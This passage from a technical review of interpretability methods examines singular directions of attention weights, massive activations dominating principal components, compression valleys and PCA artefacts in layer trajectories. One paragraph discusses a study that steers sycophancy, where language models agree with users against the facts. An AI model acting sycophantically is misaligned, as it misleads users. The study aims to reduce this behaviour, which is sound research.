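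More recently, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* pairs the pattern each singular component of a feed-forward matrix detects with the direction it writes, and measures the pair's direct causal contribution to the prediction. This measurement is better evidence than a word list, but the experiments cover only the GPT-2 family.

### Channels between attention heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for directions that one head writes and another reads. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had traced this task to particular heads. Head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0) detects the repeated name and passes this information to four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. A mover head, 9.9, copies a name to the output, and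 the inhibition heads turn its attention away from the repeated one.

They started from a composition score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced:

CS(A, B) = ‖AB‖ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score was mostly noise for whole matrices, and heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each product into its singular components, each of which writes along a single direction a. The score with the mover head's query-key product Ω then reduces to ‖Ωᵀa‖ / ‖Ω‖. The square of this score is the share of Ω that responds to a on the query side. For a random direction in this model, that share averages 1/768.

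In head 8.6, one of the 64 components scored five standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads each had one dominant component too, and head 3.0 had two. A head's other components are a good baseline because they come from the same trained matrix. The method found no such outlier between a previous-token head and an induction head (a head that helps continue repeated sequences), although these heads are known to work together. It also couldn't handle rotary position encoding, which most recent models use.

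Merullo and colleagues then changed the channels and measured the effect on inhibition, defined as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated one. Removing the best-scoring component from one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, though removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. Keeping only the best-scoring component in each inhibition head lowered the difference from 0.7 to about 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04, so the singular value was again a poor guide to importance.

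They also replaced a head's entire output with a multiple of one of these directions, so the head's input could not affect the result. Positive and negative multiples made the mover head avoid names in opposite positions, regardless of which name the sentence repeated. Control heads and other components didn't have this effect. The channel seems to carry a name's position in the list rather than the name itself.

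Swapping the channel's content between nearly identical prompts removed 97.5% of the model's average preference for the correct name and reversed its choice in 35% of cases. The corresponding figures for a direction that other researchers had optimised for this task were 111.5% and 45.1%. With longer lists, a three-dimensional space of such directions could direct the mover head to an item by its position, but the pattern began to break down at around nine or ten items. Setting the directions according to the correct answer's position raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. The researchers supplied that position, so the result shows that the channel controls the choice, but not that the model had identified the answer.

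This is a problem for the candidate-subspace test. The inhibition heads help decide between "John" and "Mary", but a position signal doesn't have to lie along the difference between the two names' unembedding vectors. Layers 7 and 8 could therefore narrow the candidates even if the share of their updates in the candidate subspace is no larger than expected by chance.

Knowing the circuit in advance made the search much easier. When Merullo and colleagues looked for new connections to the mover head, the strongest led to head 8.3, which seems to attend to plausible continuations of the text. Steering with its leading direction had inconsistent effects.

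### Singular directions as features

The channels could be peculiar to one well-studied task. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, give a more general reason to expect meaningful singular directions. In their theoretical model, hidden states are sums of feature vectors, and a head learns to attend when one feature, f, is present at the attending position and another, g, at the attended one. They prove that the trained Ω has a single nonzero singular value, with directions

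u ∝ C⁻¹f and v ∝ D⁻¹g

where C and D describe how the features at the two positions spread over the space. If they spread evenly, C and D are multiples of the identity and the singular directions are exactly the features. Otherwise, the singular directions tilt away from them. In simulations with about as much unevenness as they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75.

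Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers tested an indirect prediction. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, then a few of the terms σₖ(x · uₖ)(vₖ · y) should account for that attention. For each term, they took its value for the attended token and subtracted its average over the other tokens. They then counted how many of these differences they needed to reach the total. In the Pythia-160M heads involved in the name task, one to four were typically enough.

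This count is less impressive than it looks because some terms are negative, so the largest positive ones soon add up to more than the total. With 64 independent, normally distributed terms averaging zero and a positive total, the largest three or so would typically be enough to reach it.

A more convincing measure divides the squared average size of the terms by their average square. It equals 1 if all the terms have the same size, 1/64 if only one is nonzero, and about 0.64 if they are normally distributed. In Pythia the measure fell during training, and the fall disappeared when Franco and colleagues rotated the singular directions at random while keeping the singular values. The largest terms often belonged to the smallest singular values, so a few dominant singular values can't explain the result either.

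Their rotation, however, produces a different matrix with different attention scores. One can also split the original matrix in other ways, because for any rotation R

Ω = (UΣ^½R)(VΣ^½R)ᵀ

Each such split gives 64 terms that add up to exactly the same total. If the singular directions gave sparser terms than these alternatives, the evidence that these directions are special would be stronger.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses singular directions to trace how a model handles a single prompt. Its method, ACC++, starts from one head attending to one token. It splits the hidden state into the outputs of all earlier components and projects each output onto each singular direction of Ω. It removes the resulting pieces in order of estimated influence until the attention falls below a threshold, then repeats the search for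 the attention heads that produced the removed pieces. For models with rotary encoding, it rotates the states first. On the name task in GPT-2 small, its circuits have 154 connections on average, compared with 639 for its predecessor.

A language model described each piece based on the texts where that piece was strongest, and another test checked whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. It did for 63% of pieces in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. These figures are more informative than the 70–80% for word lists because they include a comparison with random texts. They also cover query-key directions, where word lists had mostly failed. Removing pieces shows what one head's attention depends on, but the method can't show why a feed-forward part wrote a given piece.

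ACC++ found that the signals reaching mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small have a negative cosine similarity between prompts with the two names in opposite orders. The descriptions of these signals suggest two mechanisms, one that picks out the second item of a pair and one based on repeated structure. The results of Merullo and colleagues allow a simpler explanation for part of this difference, which is that one channel encodes position by its sign, so reversing the names would reverse the signal.

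### Detokenization in the first layer

The first layer is the easiest place to test a stage claim from weights, because its input doesn't depend on earlier layers. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, did this for GPT-2 small, using whole query-key matrices instead of their singular directions. The input at position i is a token embedding eᵢ plus a position embedding pᵢ, and the normalisation divides their sum by its standard deviation sᵢ. After folding the rest of the normalisation into the weights, the attention score from position i to position j has six terms:

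(eᵢᵀΩeⱼ + pᵢᵀΩpⱼ + eᵢᵀΩpⱼ + pᵢᵀΩeⱼ) / (sᵢsⱼ) + (b · eⱼ + b · pⱼ) / sⱼ

The vector b comes from a constant that GPT-2 adds to its queries.

The first term depends on which tokens are at the two positions. For the token "iens", head 7 gives its highest values in the whole vocabulary to " sap" and "Al", which combine with it to form "sapiens" and "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues tested whether each head's first term ranks tokens that often precede the current one above the rest of the vocabulary. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Head 7 scored 0.88 and two others scored about 0.8, but four of the twelve heads scored below 0.5, the lowest at 0.29.

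Head 7's high score could partly reflect a preference for common tokens, which precede almost everything more often than rare ones do. Scoring each token's values against the usual predecessors of a different, randomly chosen token would test this. If head 7 still scored well, it would be favouring common tokens in general. Some frequent pairs, such as "of the", are also separate words rather than pieces of one word that need to be assembled.

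The two terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. One rises steadily towards the current position, and the other rises in waves. On real text at position 500, head 7's attention matched what these terms predict, but head 1's didn't because its strong preference for identical tokens outweighs them.

In at least some heads, the weights therefore favor tokens that are both close to the current one and likely to belong with it, which is what detokenization needs from attention. This agrees with the first stage described by Lad and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the model then builds a representation of the word. That would depend on the output-value products and feed-forward parts. A head with these preferences could equally help predict the next token from the last two.

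Kamoda and colleagues also point out that single-token words need no assembly, and that they can't yet explain how the model would switch the mechanism off for those words. They didn't compare the first layer with later ones, where the input depends on the text. The claim that detokenization is specific to early layers needs that comparison.

### One matrix for one input

A later layer's response to its input depends on the whole text, which weights alone don't include. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, deals with this by computing new matrices for each text. In many current models, one can write every operation as A(x)x, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. For instance, the activation function Swish multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. Golden runs the model, freezes all these factors at the values they took,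 and differentiates what remains. With xᵢ for the embedding of the i-th token, the final state is

y = Σᵢ Jᵢxᵢ

This reproduces the model's final state with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Each Jᵢ has a few large singular values, and one can again read its singular directions as tokens. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The output directions decoded to "most" and "first", and the input directions decoded to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to others with no clear connection to the prompt.

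The reconstruction holds only for that exact input, and it can be wrong about how the output changes when the input does. For example, Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x) equals 1.76 at x = 2. Freezing the sigmoid there gives the linear map 0.88x, which is exact at x = 2. At x = 3, the frozen map gives 2.64, but the true value is 2.86. Extrapolating from x = 2 with the ordinary derivative gives 2.85.

Exactness also does little to single out one matrix. For a single input vector x with output y, the matrix

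yxᵀ / ‖x‖²

reproduces y exactly, and so does its sum with any matrix that sends x to zero. It contains no trace of how the model computed y. Yet it has the lowest possible rank, its output direction decodes to the predicted token, and its input direction is the input. Low rank and sensible token lists are therefore no evidence of a mechanism by themselves.

Golden's matrices are less arbitrary than this one because they follow the model's own operations, but they still depend on which factors one freezes. Many feed-forward parts multiply two functions of the input, and freezing either one can give an exact map. For attention, Golden freezes the weights that each head assigns to positions and keeps the path through the values. The result shows what a head copied but not why it attended to that position. In the name task, it would leave out the inhibition heads' influence on where the mover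 head attends, which helps determine the answer.

Golden also used the maps of individual layers to insert concepts into unrelated text. This steering is evidence that some of the directions can affect the output, and that evidence doesn't depend on the accuracy of the reconstruction. To test whether a map also describes how the model handled the original text, one would change the input along the map's leading input directions and compare the model's response with the map's prediction.

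## What the largest principal components of activations contain

Unlike the singular directions of weights, principal components show where hidden states vary. But in the middle layers of many models, most of that variation comes from a few tokens with extreme activations, and their effect is easy to mistake for a stage of processing.

### How a few tokens take over PC1

Massive activations appear when early feed-forward layers add a vector with a very large norm to the states of a few tokens, usually including the first. These tokens then serve as attention sinks. The vector hardly depends on the text, so states with and without it differ mostly along one direction.

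If a fraction q of all tokens receives such a vector, of length L, this adds a variance of q(1 − q)L² along the vector's direction. When texts are 77 tokens long and only the first token receives the vector, q is 0.013. If L is also 50 times the typical distance of an ordinary state from the average, the added variance is about 32 times the variance of the ordinary states in all directions combined. PC1 then points along the added vector and accounts for 97% of the total variance.

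Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The table shows their results for four of these models when they reran PCA without the first position.

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
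| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first position removes the massive activations in GPT-2, and in Llama if each text begins with the usual start marker. Without the marker, other tokens in Llama apparently develop massive activations too, as they do in Pythia and Qwen.

PC1's share also depends on text length, because first tokens make up a smaller fraction of longer texts. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found a share of 88% for passages of 128 tokens, 67% for 512 and 33% for 2,049. Two studies of the same layer could therefore report very different spectra if they used passages of different lengths.

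They also followed PC1 through all 12 layers of Pythia-160M. Its share was 5% at the embedding, jumped from 59% to 93% between layers 2 and 3 (counting from zero), and did not fall substantially until the last few layers. In three untrained copies of the model it stayed at about 4% to 5% throughout, so the dominance comes from training. The final normalisation gives all states roughly the same length, which reduced PC1's share from 64% to 6%, so the unembedding never receives states so dominated by one component.

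### A direction the model needs but that says little about the text

In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, a hidden state's coefficient on the first principal component (PC1) correlates almost perfectly with the state's length. PC1 contains little else of use. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on averaged hidden states to recognise sentiment, topic and emotion. Average accuracy was 79–86%, depending on the model, and removing PC1 changed it by less than 0.2 percentage points. Classifiers given only PC1 reached 38–40%.

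The models nevertheless depend on PC1. Replacing its coefficient at every token with the overall average raised the loss from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2 and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. When Delisle and Tan instead used the average for each token's position in the text, the loss barely rose in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. These two models seem to need a large value at the right position, whatever the text. In Qwen, the position average still raised the loss to 4.44, as one would expect if the massive activations occur at positions that vary from text to text.

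So neither a large variance nor a large effect from deletion shows that a direction carries information about the next token.

### What "99% of variance explained" leaves out

Let w be PC1's share of the variance, and let U be the fraction of variance that some reconstruction fails to explain. The total splits into two parts:

U_total = w · U_PC1 + (1 − w) · U_rest

If the reconstruction fits PC1 perfectly, the first term is zero and

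U_rest = U_total / (1 − w)

If PC1 holds 97% of the variance (w = 0.97) and 99% of the total is explained, U_rest = 0.01/0.03, so a third of the variance outside PC1 is unexplained. The same correction applies to PCA. If the top ten components explain 98% of the variance and PC1 holds 97%, the other nine explain only a third of the variance outside PC1.

Delisle and Tan derived this correction for sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each hidden state from a few learned directions. The correction was accurate to within 0.2% across the models they measured. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

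PC1 also distorts the ranking of features by importance. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the same states from different random starting points, and ranked the features by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, on average 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features did not recur, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

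The reason is that one can build a single direction from other directions in many ways. Let v be the direction of PC1 and u any direction at right angles to it. Take the two features

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

and give each the coefficient a/(2 cos θ). The parts along u cancel, and the sum is exactly av. Another training run can choose a different u or θ and fit PC1 equally well. Removing one of the two features breaks the cancellation and leaves an error of (a/2) tan θ along u. When a is the size of a massive activation this error is enormous, so the feature looks important although u was an arbitrary choice.

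Delisle and Tan checked this explanation by removing only the parts of the top features perpendicular to PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole features. Splitting av between d₊ and d₋ also requires larger coefficients than using v alone, so penalizing large coefficients should discourage the split. In GPT-2, such a penalty raised the share of top features that recur from 6% to 95%.

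### The compression valley

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found what looks like direct evidence of a middle stage. They put the hidden states of one prompt into a matrix with a row for each token, took its squared singular values and divided these by their sum. This gives shares pᵢ, from which they calculated an entropy:

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy S is zero if all the states lie along one line and log N if they fill N directions equally, so exp(S) measures the effective number of dimensions. In models that predict text from left to right, S falls in the middle layers and then recovers. The fall is milder in BERT, which uses the words on both sides. Middle layers also tended to give the best embeddings (vectors used to compare or classify texts). On 32 embedding tasks, the best layer beat the last one by 2–16% on average. Skean and colleagues suggest that middle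 layers strike a balance between keeping information and discarding noise.

A defender of stages could take this valley as the point where the model discards detail and narrows its options. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace it to massive activations. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the average squared cosine between the first state and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. Then the largest singular value σ₁ satisfies

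σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the largest sum of squared projections of the states onto any one direction. Projecting onto the direction of the first state gives M + αR, so σ₁² is at least that large. The squared singular values sum to M + R, so the leading share p₁ is at least (M + αR)/(M + R). When M is much larger than R, this bound is close to 1 regardless of the directions of the other tokens' states.

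Suppose that a prompt has 100 tokens whose states are all at right angles to one another, and that the first state is 100 times as long as each of the others. The other 99 states could not be more diverse, but measures of rank disagree wildly about the whole set:

| Measure | With the first token | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nonzero singular values | 100 | 99 |
| Exponential of the entropy of the shares σᵢ/Σσ | 19.7 | 99 |
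| Exponential of the entropy of the shares σᵢ²/Σσ² | 1.1 | 99 |
| Participation ratio, (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴ | 1.02 | 99 |

The entropy of squared singular values (S), which Skean and colleagues use, drops almost as far as a measure can. They state that effective rank never exceeds exp(S). That holds for the participation ratio, but not for the version with unsquared singular values, which researchers also call effective rank. Lombardo and colleagues found a steady effective rank in the middle layers, but this need not contradict the valley, since the result can depend on the formula and the choice of tokens.

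Averaging each prompt's token vectors into one, as Skean and colleagues do for a second entropy measure across prompts, may not solve the problem. A first-token vector of norm L contributes a vector of norm L/n to the average over n tokens. Two prompts with different numbers of tokens would therefore differ along that vector's direction even if their content were the same.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward part adds to the start marker. The entropy then stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and no attention sink formed. (The paper gives these values in bits but labels the plots as normalised entropy, so they don't convert directly into a number of dimensions.)

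The altered model probably no longer works as a language model. When Delisle and Tan removed only the PC1 part of one early feed-forward output in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose from 2.6 to 10.9, near the level of random guessing. It is safer to leave the model unchanged and omit the first token from the measurement. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 then accounts for only a small share of the variance, which shows that the ordinary tokens don't collapse onto one direction in the middle layer.

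### What remains of the middle stage

In a model with a start marker, the first token's state is the same for every text. When that state produces the valley, the valley can't show that the middle layers have discarded detail or narrowed down candidates.

The changes in attention are better evidence for a stage because they come from the attention weights and don't depend on how one measures variance. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three phases, which they call mix, compress and refine, with boundaries at roughly 20% and 85% of the depth. Attention first spreads over many tokens, then goes mostly to the sink, and near the end many heads attend to specific positions such as the previous token. A head that attends to the sink copies little from other tokens, so the middle layers should move less information between positions.

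That claim is about the movement of information, which could slow down whether or not the model had any candidates for the next token. Their description of the middle phase as "halted mixing" also seems too strong, because Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers well beyond the first fifth still influence later positions. The first boundary also varies, since the mixing phase lasts only one layer in some models.

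The entropy recovers at the end partly because the states of ordinary tokens grow longer. They begin to grow at 40–60% of the depth, and the ratio of the first token's state length to theirs falls from over 1,000 to below 10. This change would raise the entropy even if the ordinary states kept their directions.

Middle layers seem to hold the most accessible information for classification. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers at every layer and found that accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth. They argue that compression helps by concentrating the useful features in fewer dimensions. But Delisle and Tan's classifiers did equally well without PC1, the dominant direction, so it contributes nothing, at least for their tasks. In Evo, a model of DNA, the best layer for embeddings comes just before the compression fully sets in, according to *Cross-Species Antimicrobial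 Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026).

Massive activations at the first token may not explain every case. Skean and colleagues also saw pronounced changes in the middle layers of Mamba, which has no attention heads and therefore no attention sinks. Large states could arise there for other reasons, and recomputing the entropy without the largest states would show whether they matter.

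### Naming the smaller components

*Representation biases* describes a bias towards easily computed features, which remains after PC1 is removed and could create an apparent stage. If an analyst keeps only the top components at each layer and a hard feature's variance grows with depth, the feature will seem to appear at the layer where its variance passes the cutoff, even if earlier layers computed it.

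PC1 can also dominate data in which massive activations play no direct part. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how each attention head in a small two-layer model responds to slight changes in the training data. For each layer, they made a table with one column for each of its eight heads, scaled the columns to equal variance, and ran PCA. PC1 still held 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. If all pairs of heads are equally correlated, these shares imply correlations of about 0.95 and 0.99. PC1 therefore describes a response the heads share, and most of the differences between heads must lie in the remaining few per cent of the variance.

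Baker and colleagues interpret components by checking which patterns, such as the start of a word or a repeated sequence, are common among the tokens with the largest coefficients. Looking only at these tokens can make a component seem more specific to one pattern than it is, because a pattern that is common among them may explain little of the variation among the rest.

Researchers can also name components based on how they collected their data. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users regardless of the facts. They wrote 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer. Both prompts in a pair end with "Answer: (A)", but option A is the user's suggestion in one and the model's own unbiased choice in the other. They took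 the difference between the two hidden states in each pair, subtracted the average difference across pairs, and ran PCA on the results. They call the top 100 or 150 components the sycophancy–honesty subspace.

The average difference between activations on the sycophantic and honest prompts reflects what the sycophantic prompts have in common, and the procedure subtracts it before finding components. The components then describe how the difference varies from question to question, which could depend on the subject or the wording of the options. Some of the components may well relate to sycophancy, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

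Chen and colleagues steer the model by multiplying the part of the state inside the subspace by β² and the rest by β. They point out that the direction of a component doesn't matter for this, so the operation can't push a state "towards honesty". Still, a larger β fairly consistently made answers more honest across three models and three datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. They make no claim about the mechanism.

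The scaling may work for a reason that has little to do with sycophancy. Later layers normalise their input, so their updates hardly grow when the state does. Multiplying the whole state by 1.8 therefore reduces the relative weight of these updates by nearly half. If the same scaling worked as well with components of differences between unrelated prompts, there would be no good reason to name the subspace after sycophancy.

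### The angle between the prediction and the main axes

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Guda reports that the unembedding vector of the predicted token lies about 84–87° from the principal axes of the hidden states. Guda calls this striking because the directions with the most variance are nearly perpendicular to the predicted token's vector.

In high dimensions, however, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed axis averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096 this is 0.016, or about 0.9° from a right angle. The cosines of 87° and 84° are 0.052 and 0.105, which are 3.3 and 6.7 standard deviations from zero. If these are angles to single axes, the predicted token's vector is closer to those axes than chance would make it. Each axis would account for 0.3–1.1% of the vector's squared length, compared with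 0.02% for a random direction.

If the figures instead describe the angle to a subspace spanned by k axes, the typical cosine for a random direction is about √(k/d). With 14 axes, roughly the effective dimension Guda found for a set of story prompts, the typical angle is 86.6° at d = 4,096, so the reported angles would be close to chance. Neither reading supports the idea that the prediction lies unusually far from the main axes.

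The angle has another problem as a measure of function. Adding the same vector c to every row of the unembedding changes all logits by the same amount, c · LN(h), so the probabilities stay the same. With a long enough c along PC1, every token's vector would point almost exactly along PC1, yet the model would make the same predictions. Only differences between rows are unaffected by c, so the comparison should use the difference between the rows for two likely tokens, or at least subtract the average row.

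Guda's own experiments show that directions at right angles to the predicted token's vector can affect the generated text. Scrambling the highest-variance directions among these at 70% of the model's depth changed the first generated token in 64% of prompts. Scrambling 12 random directions usually left the text unchanged until a much later token, but a random subspace contains far less of the state, and Guda acknowledges that this control is not entirely clean.

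### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to leave out extreme tokens. If excluding the first position isn't enough, one can exclude states by length. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan excluded states longer than five times the median, which removed 0.8% of them and reduced PC1's share at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cutoff needs checking at each layer, because at layer 30 a cutoff of 20 times the median excluded nothing. The results also cover only the tokens that remain. When Delisle and Tan trained an autoencoder for GPT-2 without the extreme states and used it on all tokens, the model's loss was 5.32, versus 4.11 with an ordinary one.

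Removing PC1 from the analysis keeps all the tokens. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the rest of each state and added PC1 back before returning the result to the model. In the models where important features had failed to recur, 73–99.5% of the top 50 now recurred. But where massive activations don't dominate PC1, removing it may also remove ordinary content from the analysis. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance, removing it brought no improvement. Removing more components isn't useful either. In Pythia-160M, removing one component raised the share of recurring features from 4% to 86%, and removing between two and 50 gave shares between 74% and 90%.

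Whitening divides the coefficient on each component by its standard deviation. Afterwards all directions have the same variance, so no component is the largest, and whitening is useful only as preparation for another analysis. It also amplifies directions that contain mostly noise, which analysts limit by adding a small constant to each variance before dividing.

Delisle and Tan set the constant to a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all the other components together have about a thousandth of PC1's variance, so at most about a dozen of them can have variances above the constant. Their whitening therefore mainly shrank PC1 relative to the other components. That may be why it reduced the error outside PC1 by 39%, close to the 38% from removing PC1, while raising the total error to 2.4 times its previous value.

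The largest principal components depend on the choice of inner product. Ordinary PCA measures the squared length of a state h as hᵀh. Multiplying the states by the square root of G before running PCA changes this to hᵀGh, where G is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. If G = WᵀW, this is the squared length of the logits Wh. In the earlier example with three coordinates, where the readout was (0, 0, 5), the third coordinate would then hold all the variance instead of 0.04%.

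This choice depends on what uses the state. WᵀW suits the final layer, but it doesn't account for what later layers do with an earlier state. It also gives rare tokens as much weight as likely ones, which is the problem Xu identified. Weighting tokens by their probability fixes that, but then G differs from text to text and one has to average it. WᵀW also misses components that act through the normalisation to change only the model's confidence.

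Whatever the metric, components should recur in new samples. For independent, normally distributed data, sampling error tilts component i towards component j by an angle (in radians) of roughly

√(λᵢλⱼ) / ( |λᵢ − λⱼ| √n )

where the λs are their variances and n is the number of samples. If one variance is 10% larger than the other, 50,000 samples give an error of about 3°. With 200 samples the formula gives over 40°, too large for the approximation to hold, and the two components are effectively interchangeable. The plane they span can still be stable, so it is often better to interpret the plane than either direction. Tokens from the same text are not independent, which makes the effective n smaller than the number of tokens.

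To test stability, one can split the texts into two halves, run PCA on each, and compare the principal angles between the two subspaces with those between random subspaces. The sycophancy subspace would be hard to test this way with the existing data, because 100 centred differences have at most 99 components, fewer than the 100 or 150 that Chen and colleagues keep. A PC1 produced by massive activations would pass easily, since every sample contains the same kind of extreme token. Stability can therefore rule out accidents of sampling without showing that a component has anything to do with the prediction.

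## Patterns that principal component analysis produces by itself

PCA can itself create a pattern that recurs in every sample but reveals little about the model. For example, when analysts run PCA on a token's hidden states at successive layers and plot the path from one state to the next, they often see a smooth curve that bends in the middle. A path made of independent updates gives the same curve, so the curve alone doesn't show that the model works in stages.

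### A path with no stages

Take T states, and suppose that each of the T − 1 updates between them has length one and is at right angles to all the others. No update continues or reverses an earlier one, so nothing divides the path into stages. With four states, the path runs along three edges of a cube:

(0, 0, 0) → (1, 0, 0) → (1, 1, 0) → (1, 1, 1)

PCA gives three components with 68%, 20% and 12% of the variance. The states have these coordinates on the first two:

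| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | −0.85 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| PC2 | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |

PC2 groups states 2 and 3 together and separates them from the two ends of the path. An analyst could call states 2 and 3 the middle stage, although the same kind of change happens at every step.

The general case follows from a little linear algebra. Let the rows of H be the centred states and the rows of U the updates. Let B be the matrix that subtracts each state from the next, so that BH = U. The updates are perpendicular unit vectors, so UUᵀ = I. Solving for H gives H = B⁺U, where B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of B (the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none). The centred Gram matrix, which contains the dot products between all pairs of centred states, is then

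HHᵀ = B⁺(B⁺)ᵀ = (BᵀB)⁺ = L⁺

The matrix L = BᵀB has 2s on its diagonal, except for a 1 at each end, and −1s beside the diagonal. Mathematicians call it the Laplacian of a path graph, a row of T points with each joined to the next. Its eigenvectors are cosines. For k from 1 to T − 1, component k has

variance 1 / (4 sin²(πk/2T)) and a coordinate at state t proportional to cos(πk(t − ½)/T)

(The variances here are sums of squares over the T states, and add up to (T² − 1)/6.)

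A 32-layer model has 33 states, counting the embedding. The first three of its 32 components account for 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. PC1 moves steadily from one extreme to the other, while PC2 reverses direction at mid-depth and returns to where it started. PC1 follows cos θ and PC2 follows cos 2θ, which equals 2cos²θ − 1, so plotting PC2 against PC1 gives part of a parabola. PC3 reverses direction twice, one third and two thirds of the way through the model.

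The plot can easily seem to show stages, because PC2 changes sign at 25% and 75% of the depth. The breakpoint method found boundaries at the same depths on a featureless parabola. The plane of the first two components also distorts distances. The first and last updates look about a fifth as long as the middle one, so the earliest and latest layers seem to bunch together, as if little happened there.

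### How far real updates can depart from this

The result also holds approximately for a random walk in many dimensions, because independent random steps are then nearly perpendicular. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that the share of component k approaches 6/(π²k²) as the walk gets longer. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched this closely. The steps can favour some directions over others, as long as they vary in many more directions than there are steps. (For finite walks, one should use the exact variances above. The paper's finite formula divides by the total squared distance from the starting point instead of from the mean, which makes the shares about three times too small.)

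A transformer's updates are not random, but Lombardo and colleagues measured small cosines between updates and states, as perpendicular updates would produce. Real updates also differ in length, and longer ones near the end move the bend to later layers.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed walks whose steps are related. If every step includes the same constant drift, PC1 aligns with the drift, and the remaining components behave like those of a walk without it. A pull towards a fixed point spreads the variance more evenly over the components. Departures from the expected shares of variance can therefore be informative even when the curve is not.

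They also ran PCA on the weights of an image classifier, ResNet-50, over the course of its training. Apart from a dominant first component, the variances matched those of a random walk. The network reached 71% validation accuracy, so it had clearly learned. When the variances match the random-walk baseline, the plot can't show whether the change was purposeful or random.

### The same curve in neuroscience and genetics

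Population geneticists found this problem earlier. Novembre and Stephens (2008) showed that wave patterns in maps of genetic variation, which researchers had taken for traces of ancient migrations, can arise without any migration because neighbouring populations tend to be genetically similar. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) reported in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* that these patterns can also hide the signs of migrations that did happen. Transformer layers are like these populations in that the state at each layer resembles the states at nearby layers more than those at distant ones.

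In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) called such waves "phantom oscillations". Commenting on that work in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that dimensionality reduction optimises a particular statistical property of the data, which need not lead to the most intuitive explanation.

Small differences in timing can produce extra components as well. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) considers neurons that all follow one signal z(t), each with its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. The response of neuron i is then

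aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

PCA finds one component shaped like the signal and another shaped like its rate of change, although there is only one signal. The same could happen across layers. If a model makes a single change, but at slightly different depths in different directions of the hidden state, the second component will be a bump around the depth of that change, which would look like a short transitional stage.

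### A path that does have stages

Suppose a model really does have three stages of equal length. All updates within a stage point in the same direction, at right angles to those of the other stages. The path again follows three edges of a cube, this time with many small steps along each. With many layers, the three components account for 77%, 15% and 8% of the variance. PC2 rises through the first stage, stays level through the second and falls through the third, so the plot is again an arc, but with three straight segments.

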